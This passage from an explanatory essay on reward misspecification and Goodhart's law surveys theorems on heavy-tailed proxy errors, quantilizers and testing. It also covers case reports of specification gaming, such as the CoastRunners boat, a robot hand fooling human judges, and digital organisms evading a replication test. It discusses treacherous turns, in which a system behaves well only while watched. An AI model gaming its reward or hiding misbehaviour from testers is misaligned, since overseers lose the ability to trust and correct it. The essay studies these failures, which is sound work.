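| Top 1 in 9,000 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Top 1 in 3 million | 0.90 | 0.53 |

With exponential errors, a perfect output is about 22,000 times as likely as a worthless one to clear any bar above 1. Raising the bar leaves this ratio unchanged, so the average stays at 0.90, as in the weak law. With power-law errors, the ratio is 8 for a bar of 2 and only 1.4 for a bar of 10. Nearly every output that clears the higher bar has a huge error, and a worthless output is almost as likely to get one as a perfect output. As the bar keeps rising, the average eventually returns to 0.50, its value without selection.

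The heavy-tailed scorer looks better on any ordinary test. Its errors have a standard deviation of 0.058, compared with 0.1 for the other scorer, and it picks better outputs at the 10% and 5% levels. A designer who compared the two under mild selection would therefore choose the heavy-tailed scorer, which fails under strong selection. This supports the second claim well, at least for errors of this form.

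El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors: selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between score and value. This limit is roughly the top half for a correlation of 0.9, the top 14% for 0.99 and the top 1% for 0.99995. The rule is crude. In the example above it gives 20%, but the average true value peaks at around 5%.

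Heavy tails can also help the designer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if value follows a power law with a heavier tail than the error, the highest scores come to reflect value almost perfectly. For example, when a few research ideas are worth thousands of times more than the rest, an extreme score is more likely to result from an exceptionally valuable idea than from a very large error.

All of this assumes that errors are independent of value, which is doubtful, because an exploit combines high error with low value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption. When value and error are jointly normal and value varies more than error, dependence changes the numbers but not the kind of outcome. As with the bell curves in the previous section, the correlation among top scorers falls towards zero while the average value keeps rising, which Majka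 and El-Mhamdi call benign.

In their other case, which is much worse, value follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of zero, error follows a power law, and the largest errors fall on the outputs with the least value. As the bar rises, the average value of the outputs that clear it tends to zero. They call only this outcome "strong", so the heavy-tailed scorer in the table is a weak case by their definitions. They also find, surprisingly, that value falls faster as the bar rises if the error has a lighter tail. But fewer outputs clear a given bar when large errors are rarer. If the fraction of outputs kept is held fixed instead, the shape of the tail makes almost no difference in their example once selection is severe.

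El-Mhamdi and Hoang go further with an example in which value falls without limit as selection increases, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of value. The errors only need to have a heavier tail where value is lower. They also simulated a recommender system whose users come to like whatever they have already been shown. The measure used to choose between systems underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate systems, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction, but the candidate that scored highest on it had a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate available.

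### When a KL penalty fails

The KL penalty can only help if the reward model is accurate close to the starting policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the starting policy, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

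The construction takes a very high score t and raises the probability of scoring above t to c/t, leaving everything else in proportion. The average reward rises by roughly c or more, because the policy now scores at least t about c/t of the time. The KL divergence rises by roughly (c/t) · log[(c/t)/q], where q is the old probability of scoring above t.

Let c be 10 and let q be 1/t³, a power law. With t at 1,000, the policy produces extreme outputs 1% of the time and the divergence is about 0.15. With t at a million, it produces them once in 100,000 times and the divergence is about 0.0003, for the same gain of at least 10. If the tail is exponential instead, so that q is e^(−t), the divergence approaches 10 as t grows. Extreme outputs start out so rare in this case that making them even slightly common requires a large divergence.

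A policy like this behaves exactly like the starting policy 99,999 times out of 100,000, so its true value is hardly any better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. By "catastrophic" they mean that optimisation achieves nothing; the policy need not do any damage. Someone reading a few hundred outputs would almost certainly see nothing unusual. The average reward would look suspiciously high only if the sample included one of the extreme outputs.

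Heavy tails also break the previous section's formula for the best policy, because its rescaling constant Z becomes infinite for every β. The objective then has no best policy, since any policy can be improved on. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when tails are light and errors are independent of value, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as β shrinks, provided that value itself has no upper limit.

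The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow, which could still allow real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, as some developers do. Once the average reward is very high, making the rare exploits more extreme raises that average more than improving ordinary answers does.

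They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, on two open models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The results mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring sequences but found none worth exploiting, since producing the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 at a divergence of 13. This is reassuring about those two models, but they are small, and a sample of 16,000 can't reveal much about outputs rarer than one in several thousand.

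Capping the reward prevents this failure by removing the heavy tail. A test suite that only returns pass or fail has such a cap, but it can still reward a worthless output that passes. The one-in-10,000 flaw from the previous section had a reward advantage of only one unit and still took over at a low enough β, so light tails don't protect against this kind of flaw.

### How much a designer would have to specify

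The tail results concern proxies that stop tracking value. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when a very capable agent with an imperfect proxy would leave people worse off than an agent that does nothing useful. They answer this for what they call consequentialist objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of how the agent achieved them.

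Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is the highest expected true reward of a policy chosen without any information about the world or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the true reward when an extremely capable agent maximises an arbitrary reward function. They expect this to be far lower, because the agent would rearrange the world to increase a meaningless score. They set a safety threshold between the two baselines and call any true reward below it catastrophic.

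Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the true reward, in bits, that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) · KL(T ‖ b)

T is the safety threshold, and b is the arbitrary-reward baseline plus half a standard deviation. The KL divergence is between two coin flips, one with probability T of heads and the other with probability b. The chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, is p.

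The factor 1/p arises because the designer must write the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes are achievable. Suppose outcomes fall into a million groups and only one group, unknown in advance, will be achievable. Naming one safe outcome is then almost certainly useless. The proxy has to pick out a safe outcome in most of the million groups, and specifying each one takes some information.

With T at 0.5, b at 0.01 and p at one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. Developers already train models on far more data than that, though the bound counts only information about the true reward. Marklund and colleagues estimate a much larger figure for a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. They treat each outcome as a complete record of prompts, data and logs, which is perhaps terabytes in size, and multiply this by millions or billions.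 For the formula to give even one terabyte per outcome, b would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. That is conceivable if nearly all possible records are noise, but the conclusion depends heavily on how outcomes are counted.

It depends even more on the assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent. Under that assumption, an agent that learned one blackout was bad would learn nothing about a blackout a second longer. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into cells, with the same reward throughout a cell and independence only between cells. They argue that the bound stays large because similar outcomes should be about equally hard to reach. This is plausible for narrow cells. But if the cells are as broad as "the grid keeps running", a capable agent could reach one almost every time, so p would be close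 to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits. The theorem therefore doesn't settle how well an agent can generalise from the preferences it has been given, which is arguably the main point in dispute.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are achievable, that the agent knows its environment and maximises perfectly, and that the proxy never changes. Marklund and colleagues see continual updating of the proxy as a promising way to avoid the theorem's conclusion. They note that today's models, which developers train for a limited time and then freeze, do not explicitly maximise anything once deployed.

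Their other result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents that optimise less hard because a KL penalty holds them close to the best uninformed policies. However little information the designer can provide, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure then does better on average than those policies. The law requires finitely many policies and outcomes, and some real difference in quality among the best uninformed policies. It holds because, under very light pressure, true reward changes in proportion to the covariance between proxy and true reward over the starting policies. Any proxy with a positive covariance therefore helps at first, just as any angle below 90 degrees did for Karwowski and colleagues. But the law guarantees only that a suitable proxy and pressure exist. A designer who already has a proxy cannot use the law to work out how much pressure is safe, and the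 gain may be tiny.

### Errors where nobody has looked

To apply any of these theorems to an actual reward, a designer must know the largest error over all policies, an upper limit on the angle, or the shape of the error distribution's tail. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the point at which optimisation turns harmful therefore can't be located in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. They also consider the strong form of Goodhart's law the plausible default. The theorems do not establish this, because the harmful cases require heavy-tailed errors or errors concentrated on bad outcomes. The only direct measurements described here found mostly light tails. The theorems also don't rule out finding the turning point during training, if the true reward can be measured along the way.

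Testing before training gives limited information about rare errors. If people check 10,000 ordinary outputs and find no serious error, they can be 95% confident that such errors occur less than about three times in 10,000. If errors did occur at that rate and the scorer rated them highest, the highest-scoring of another 10,000 outputs would still be a serious error about 95% of the time. The check also gives no information about outputs that the starting model practically never produces but a trained one might.

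The two scorers in the table show how little a sample may reveal. Errors above 0.5 affect about 0.7% of the light-tailed scorer's outputs but only 0.2% of the heavy-tailed scorer's. The heavy-tailed scorer makes more errors than the light-tailed one only above about 0.7, and errors that large affect fewer than one output in a thousand. A tester with a few hundred graded outputs would most likely see none of them and would have good reason to prefer the wrong scorer.

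## The argument that weak optimisation leaves flaws unnoticed

An objective can seem to work only because the optimiser never finds its best solution. Suppose researchers want a program to learn which English and Japanese words mean the same thing. One neural network turns an English word e into a list of numbers f(e), another turns a Japanese word j into g(j), and the matrices A and B map both lists into a shared space. For each pair of translations, training tries to minimise

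‖A f(e) − B g(j)‖²

which is the squared distance between the two words in that space. The distance can't be less than zero, and it is exactly zero for every pair if A and B contain only zeros. The best solution therefore puts every word of both languages at the same point, which is useless.

The method often works because training starts from random matrices and usually stops at a usable solution other than all zeros. Some machine-learning researchers still consider the problem badly formulated, because it relies on the optimiser failing. They accept that optimisers often fail on hard problems and that people need to plan for this, but they object to hoping for failure. Requiring each coordinate in the shared space to have a variance of one is an easy fix, since it rules out the all-zero solution.

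This criticism of how objectives are written also helps explain why flaws go unnoticed. Someone who looks only at the results can't tell a sound objective from a broken one that the optimiser fails to optimise, because both produce useful translations. A better optimiser would reveal the difference, and so would trying A = B = 0 by hand.

Researchers also rely on the optimiser falling short when they encode what they know in the starting values for training. A perfect optimiser would reach the same best solution from any starting point, so that knowledge would be lost. The usual defence is that people stop training early, which has much the same effect as penalising distance from the start. Suppose the objective is the squared distance from some optimum, and each training step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. Ten steps cover 65% of the way, and adding a penalty of 0.54 times the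 squared distance from the start puts the best solution at the same place. But if someone with a faster computer runs 100 steps, training without the penalty covers 99.997% of the way, while the penalised version still stops at 65%. The extra steps remove the limit that early stopping provided, even if nobody meant to remove it.

The second claim extends this reasoning to specifications in general and depends on three premises. First, designers judge a specification mainly by the behaviour they see under it. Second, a weak optimiser rarely produces the behaviour for which the proxy reward and the intended objective differ, even if the proxy rewards it highly. Third, reading the specification does not reliably reveal the difference, because there are too many possible behaviours to consider. If these premises hold, good behaviour under a weak optimiser is poor evidence that the specification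 is sound.

Any of these premises can be false in a particular case. Reading was enough to find both the all-zero solution and Van Roy's staging post. If a scorer overrates an output that makes up half of what a model produces, anyone who reads ten outputs will almost certainly see it. The argument is about flaws that are both rare in ordinary behaviour and hard to deduce.

### A wider choice of policies

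Arbital's *Context disaster* applies the argument to AI systems that become more capable after people have tested them. Let U(π) be the value of a policy π under the objective that the system pursues, and V(π) its value under the intended objective, with zero as the value of never running the system. Let Π₁ be the policies that the system can find and carry out today, and Π₂ the larger set available to it later. A context disaster happens when

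- π₁ has the highest U in Π₁, and V(π₁) > 0
- π₂ has the highest U in Π₂, and V(π₂) < 0

In this argument, the system's objective and decision rule stay the same, and only its options change. In Arbital's example, programmers train a system to make people smile. While it has few options, it can only do this by performing its tasks well. Later it controls some simple robots and discovers that it can make people smile by tickling them, and later still it learns enough about people to consider giving them heroin. If two objectives, U and V, rank every policy in the initial set Π₁ the same way, no test confined to Π₁ can distinguish them, however long it runs.

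The two inequalities describe something that can happen but do not make it likely. A wider choice can also produce better results, as it did in the bell-curve example. For the outcome to get worse, the new options must include some that the objective badly overrates. According to Arbital, people who expect AI alignment to be difficult should rate their surprise at about 1 on a scale of 1 to 10 if good results in development did not carry over to a smarter system.

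The argument is a reply to what the philosopher John Danaher calls the safety test objection, which holds that rigorous tests in a constrained environment before release should ensure that an AI system poses no existential risk. Arbital adds a version based on capability, in which a careful engineer watches each system while it is weak and lets only the well-behaved ones become strong. Arbital replies that drawing balls from one barrel gives a statistical guarantee about further draws from that barrel but none about a different barrel. It accepts that draws from one barrel can still be informative about a similar one. How similar a weak system is to its stronger successor is therefore an empirical question, which the argument leaves open.

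The objection can also fail if designers don't know how to build a system that passes the test. Every candidate then fails, and eventually somebody lowers the standard.

Yudkowsky states the second claim most directly in an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He writes that problems that appear in highly intelligent systems "may fail to show up at safe lower levels of intelligence", or may return after a first fix. His subject is broader than reward specification and includes deception by the system. He also assumes that the first serious failure could kill everyone, leaving no one to learn from it. The urgency he attaches to the claim depends on that assumption, but the claim that problems may go unnoticed does not.

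### How repairs can hide a flaw

Testing usually turns up some bad behaviour, which programmers then correct. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how these corrections can make the underlying flaw harder to see. In its example, a system maximises human happiness, measured from brain states. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. With more computing power, it begins planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 from the score whenever the system gives anyone heroin. It turns to cocaine, so they penalise every prohibited drug, and then it looks for a new drug that is not on the list.

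The programmers next penalise the forcible use of any psychoactive drug. The system plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin, then to pay people to administer it, and then to persuade people to take it voluntarily. After the programmers penalise persuasion, the system goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems to be solved. Eventually the system becomes too capable for anyone to edit if it resists, and it finds a way to make human brains produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

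The programmers never changed the reason drugs scored well. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* argues that a banned behaviour probably had a high value under the original reward, so similar behaviours are likely to have high values too.

Suppose an objective overrates 20 related behaviours, and the system can currently perform only four of them. Testers see all four, the programmers penalise each one, and the testers find nothing wrong in the next round, although the objective still overrates the other 16. Before the repairs, testers had good evidence that the objective was flawed, but now their results look the same as they would if it were sound. Arbital predicts that developers who rely on testing will wrongly conclude from such early, harmless failures that they have learned to handle the problem.

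Repairs don't always go this way. Arbital gives three conditions: the system searches for anything that meets its criterion, the options are too varied for anyone to check them all, and the designers can't define exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, a designer who bans the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none is equivalent to it. Chess has far too many positions to check, but checkmate has an exact definition, so designers don't have to keep correcting what counts as winning. The brick-stacking arm was also manageable, and its designers corrected the rewards.

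A commenter on the page named Paul agrees with most of this but doubts that sensible people would build such a system. Maximising an explicit goal with improvised penalties "looks totally doomed" to him, so he reads the story as a reason to choose a different design. The page's author suggests that their real disagreement may be about whether advanced systems will maximise anything over a large set of options. If such systems won't, the story has little bearing on them.

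### What a clean test record is worth

Tests can miss a rare flaw even if the system never gains a new option. Suppose a corner case occurs on average once in every 100,000 episodes, and each test is an ordinary episode. The formula used earlier for the rare flawed output gives only about a 1% chance of seeing it in 1,000 tests. If people then use the system a million times, the corner case will occur ten times on average. Testers would need about 69,000 tests for an even chance of finding it in advance, and about 300,000 for a 95% chance.

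A clean record of 1,000 tests is therefore almost no evidence against a flaw this rare. A designer who initially put the probability of the flaw at 50% should lower it only to 49.75%. After 300,000 clean tests, the estimate should be about 5%. By contrast, 1,000 clean tests are strong evidence against a flaw that occurs once in 100 episodes, because the chance that such a flaw would never appear in them is only about four in 100,000.

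Optimisation pressure makes the flaw more likely to be found if the scorer overrates the flawed episode. Suppose testers generate 100 episodes, keep the one with the highest proxy reward, and do this 1,000 times. They still examine only 1,000 episodes, but these are selected from 100,000. If the flawed episode gets the highest possible score, selection raises their chance of seeing it from 1% to 63%.

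Selection only helps people find flaws that raise the score, and it hides the rest. That may be acceptable if the system will face the same selection in use, because the hidden flaws will be rare there too. It is dangerous if people test the system with selection and then use it without selection.

### Limiting optimisation also limits harm

The best reply to the second claim is that weak optimisation protects people from the flaws it fails to reveal. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, made this idea precise with a kind of agent she called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces the proposal, gives the example of a system that maximises its stock market winnings even if that causes a crash. A quantilizer would instead try to do well without looking for the most extreme strategy.

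*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes how a quantilizer works. Designers start with a trusted distribution of actions, such as human demonstrations, rank the actions by proxy reward, and choose a fraction q. The quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. With q = 1 it imitates the demonstrations, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions they contain.

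The limit on harm takes two steps to derive. Keeping only the top fraction q means that the remaining probabilities add up to q, so they must be divided by q to add up to one again. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing an action a, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

for every action. Now let c(a) be the cost of an action that the proxy leaves out, where the cost is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of the trusted distribution. The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is, only that it is low on average under D.

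A flaw that occurs once in 100,000 trusted episodes occurs at most once in 1,000 under a quantilizer with q = 0.01. A maximiser choosing from the same episodes would produce the flaw every time if the flawed episode scored highest. The quantilizer's limit is also stricter than a KL penalty, because it applies to each action separately. In the catastrophic Goodhart example, the policy had a divergence of 0.0003 but produced extreme outputs ten trillion times as often as the starting model, while this quantilizer can't make any output more than 100 times as common.

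The same fraction q also determines how likely testers are to discover the flaw. The following figures are for the flaw that occurs once in 100,000 trusted episodes, assuming that it scores high enough to remain in the top fraction each time:

| q | Expected appearances in a million uses | Chance of appearing in 1,000 tests | Expected appearances in use, if designers repair what tests reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
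| 1 | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10% | 90 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 63% | 370 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.4 |

Lowering the pressure reduces both harm and discovery, because both depend on how often the flaw appears. The worst result in the last column comes from moderate pressure. At q = 0.01, the flaw is common enough to do plenty of damage but still has a 37% chance of getting through the tests. Harm is lower under weaker optimisation because the flaw stays rare, and under stronger optimisation because the tests almost always reveal it. The benefit of stronger optimisation depends on a complete repair. If the designers block only one variant of the flaw, as in the heroin story, strong optimisation can bring out another.

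However, designers can test a system at one setting and use it at another. If they test at q = 0.001 and use the system at q = 1, the tests will almost certainly reveal the flaw, and if they miss it, it should appear only about ten times in a million uses. Deliberate searches for flaws before deployment rely on this difference. But the strongly optimised version must be safe to test. A simulated arm can drop bricks without doing harm, but a trading system that might crash the stock market has to be tested in a simulated market, which may lack the weakness that the system would exploit in the real one.

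In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky doubts that reproducing problems early will be enough for the most dangerous ones. Researchers would have to predict every serious problem, reproduce it early, and find a solution that also works on the real version. These conditions are demanding if the first missed problem is fatal. Reproducing even some ordinary reward flaws early is useful, because designers can repair the rest when they appear.

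The guarantee for quantilizers covers only a single choice. If an agent makes a separate choice at each of three steps with q = 0.01, a harmful sequence could become a million times as common. The guarantee also requires a limit on how much the proxy underrates actions. Carey splits the true reward into the explicit reward and an implicit part that the designer never wrote down, and assumes only that the implicit part is acceptable on average over the demonstrations. If the implicit part can be very positive as well as very negative, a few excellent demonstrations can offset some terrible ones in the average. A quantilizer might then select only the terrible ones, and there is no lower limit on its performance. Plain imitation has the best guarantee in that case.

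Carey also tested the method on three simple tasks with deliberately bad proxies, and agents trained to maximise the proxy gamed it in all three. In the first, a car in a valley was meant to reach the finish quickly but earned reward for being far to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill. In the second, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and it fell over. In the third, a pinball video game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, a tactic that lets players score indefinitely and that Carey counted as cheating.

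The quantilizers earned a higher true reward than these agents every time. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey suggests that errors in learning from a limited set of demonstrations may explain such gaps between theory and practice. The results support the reply about harm, at least for proxies this bad. They also fit the second claim, because someone who saw only the quantilizers would have had less reason to suspect the proxies. Carey notes that designers sometimes value an agent's gaming because they can use it to correct the reward or the simulated physics.

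Whether a flaw should come out early also depends on how much harm the first failure does. *AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne) compares safety measures to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall. The chalk lets her climb higher, so she falls further. If a safety failure is certain, and failures are worse in more powerful systems, then any measure that postpones the first failure makes it worse. The paper presents this as a puzzle with an implausible conclusion and discusses several replies, including that people learn more from a serious fall than from a slight one, which would be a reason to give her the chalk. The flipped brick suggests otherwise for reward flaws, since a harmless failure was enough to identify the mistake. The argument also assumes that failure is certain. If designers can find the flaw through a strong search in simulation, they can postpone failure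 in real use without leaving the flaw in place.

### Problems that more training pressure does not reveal

An agent can behave badly even when its reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, the player runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it elsewhere. The agent often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent had learned a different goal that happened to earn the same reward during training.

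More optimisation on the same levels would not have revealed that the agent had learned the wrong goal. An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that seeks the right-hand end take the same route and earn the same reward, so further training makes both faster without favouring either. By contrast, the arm that flipped bricks earned more reward for the wrong behaviour, so more training made that behaviour more common. To find a misgeneralised goal, testers need to change the situation, for example by moving the coin. A designer who treats every failure as a flaw in the reward may waste time rewriting a reward that was correct.

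More pressure can also fail to help when an agent behaves well because it expects to be tested. Such an agent predicts that its programmers would change its objective if it misbehaved, so it behaves well until they can no longer stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the later change in behaviour a treacherous turn. Arbital treats it as a second kind of context disaster, in which only the programmers expect the current policy to turn out well, whereas in the first kind the system expects this too. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who doped for years without failing the tests that would have ended his career.

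Training harder against misbehaviour may not solve this, because a penalty for what testers catch equally favours systems that don't misbehave and systems that misbehave only when nobody can catch them. A stronger optimiser might even find the second kind more easily, if concealment takes more skill than the weaker one had. The usual remedy for a latent flaw is to optimise harder and watch what happens, but the results would then look reassuring because the misbehaviour was hidden.

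Danaher objects that, by this reasoning, no amount of testing could rule out a treacherous turn, because good behaviour might always be a pretence. People could even have already built a dangerous system that is hiding its intentions. In a summary published by IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, he compares this reasoning to sceptical theism, which defends belief in God by arguing that apparent evils may serve good purposes beyond human understanding, so no observed evil can count as evidence against God.

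Yudkowsky replies, in a passage Arbital quotes, that this suspicion is ordinary good sense about people who have something to gain. If someone promises you a billion dollars on Wednesday in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you, asking for five-dollar bills on Tuesday won't show that they're honest, because a con man would hand them over too. Other evidence is needed, and for an AI system he suggests recording its thought processes from the start, so that the record includes the first intention to hide anything.

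The disagreement depends on how perfect the concealment is. Suppose designers think there is a 10% chance that a system is only pretending. If a pretender never slips, 1,000 clean tests leave that figure at 10%, and Danaher is right that more tests of the same kind won't help. If a pretender slips once in 1,000 tests on average, 1,000 clean tests lower the figure to about 4%, and 5,000 lower it to less than 0.1%.

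## Case reports of agents exploiting their objectives

Researchers shared stories about programs that exploited their objectives long before anyone proved theorems on the subject. The cases below date from the early 1990s to 2018 and mostly involve small programs in simulated worlds. Today's systems differ from those programs in size, training and capabilities.

Many of the stories come from evolutionary computation. An evolutionary algorithm scores each design in a population and copies the best with random changes to make the next generation. The scoring rule, or fitness function, is the specification, and running more generations raises the optimisation pressure. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists and published 32 from the 90 submissions, calling the result a "greatest hits" collection.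 The people who submitted the chosen stories became co-authors, so the accounts are largely first-hand. Only two of the paper's four categories concern flaws, one covering fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing and the other covering bugs in software or hardware. The remaining two cover good solutions that nobody expected and evolved results that resemble living things.

The other main collection covers AI more widely. In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, merged several existing lists into one of about 30 examples and added a form for submitting new ones. She includes clear exploits and leaves out solutions that are merely poor. Two years later Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, a 2026 collection, claims over three thousand cases, mostly from language-model agents, a newer kind of system.

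### Rewards that measured the wrong thing

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the first-hand account of the most famous case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The OpenAI team assumed that the score would reflect the race and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

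A screen recording made the problem obvious, but a person looking only at the benchmark would have seen an agent that beat people at racing. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalls that his co-author Dario Amodei said "I love this boat" when he found the behaviour, because it explained the safety problem.

Krakovna and colleagues class the targets as a shaping reward, which suggests the team added them. But in the interview *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei explains that the points were part of the game's code and that the team could not change them. The mistake was to treat the game's score as a measure of racing. The 2016 post describes no fix, but it suggests learning from human players, adding human judgements, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. It warns that the last approach could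 also go wrong. An agent that learned from games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road never matters much.

Peter Krcah repaired a reward, and the repair led to a new exploit. He was evolving simulated creatures to jump, and he first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, and occasionally a tall tower that stood still, because its centre of gravity was already high. Krcah therefore changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground.

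In the new results, some creatures were extremely tall, and their scores were almost ten times those of the earlier jumps. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. This somersault counted as an enormous jump because the foot had started as the lowest block.

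The obvious next fix, scoring the lowest point of the whole body at every moment, might also have failed, because a tall creature could quickly pull up its legs and be clear of the ground while it fell.

### Errors in the simulated world

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Solutions scored well if they put little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

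This was too good to be true, but no one could find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so suspicion fell on the physics simulator. The solutions were producing a force too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress for what would have been a terrible landing. Lehman and colleagues trace later work on using evolution to find software faults back to this experiment, but they don't describe how Feldt corrected the simulator.

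Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells in a simulator that saved computing time by taking larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps so large that a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a corrective force. This added energy, which let the robots vibrate quickly across the floor. To fix this, the team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the time step was calculated.

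Low stress and fast movement were reasonable objectives. A designer could have studied either fitness function for a long time without finding the flaw, because the flaw was in the physics code.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that these cases matter even though the real world has no simulator bugs. The underlying problem, they say, is a false assumption about the environment, and designers make those about the real world too. Someone who sets an AI system to optimise traffic might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes. Agents can also exploit learned simulators. *Specification gaming examples in AI* includes an agent that practised inside a neural network's imitation of a video game and found ways of moving that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming.

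### Judges that can be fooled

Written rewards are easy to get wrong, so people could judge the behaviour instead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on the answers and trained the agent on the rewards that model predicted.

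OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. The team added thick white lines to the scene so that the human judges could estimate depth.

The method had two safeguards, but neither addressed this problem. First, people kept comparing new clips during training, which Christiano and colleagues found prevents the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. That works when the reward model doesn't match the judges' opinions, but here the judges themselves were mistaken, and asking them again would only have confirmed the error. Second, the method assumes a 10% chance that a judge answers at random, which allows for occasional slips but not for an illusion that deceives everyone in the same way. The judges couldn't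 have reported the exploit because it looked like a grasp to them, and finding it required information that was missing from the clips.

Automatic tests have the same weakness. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while but then began to rise, which confused him.

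The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. They therefore passed the test and then copied themselves faster outside it. Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as the normal environment. Replication rates kept rising, because organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

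The test deleted the fast replicators it detected and left the ones it couldn't. These organisms could not expect a test or intend to deceive anyone. People who raise the earlier worry, that AI systems may misbehave only when nobody can catch them, usually assume that such systems can plan. Ofria's experiment suggests that selection can produce a crude version of the same behaviour without planning.

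### How people noticed

In nearly all these cases, somebody saw behaviour that looked absurd or a score that looked too good. Ofria's case is a partial exception, since he noticed the problem only because he had a second measurement of replication that did not depend on the test.

Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look regularly at what their simulated solutions do. This helps with obvious failures, such as a somersaulting pole, but is less useful when it takes expertise to recognise nonsense. Marc Schoenauer describes using evolution to work out the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. The fitness function was a standard one in geology, and the experimenters were delighted with the high scores. An expert then found that the solutions were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" would accept.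 Without the expert's review, the team might have published these results.

Either collection would be unlikely to include an exploit that looks normal and earns only a decent score. The closest case is the grasping hand, which looked normal from only one camera. The cases therefore give the second claim only modest support, because they show that flaws went unnoticed before training but not how many went unnoticed afterwards.

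### Would a careful reviewer have caught these flaws?

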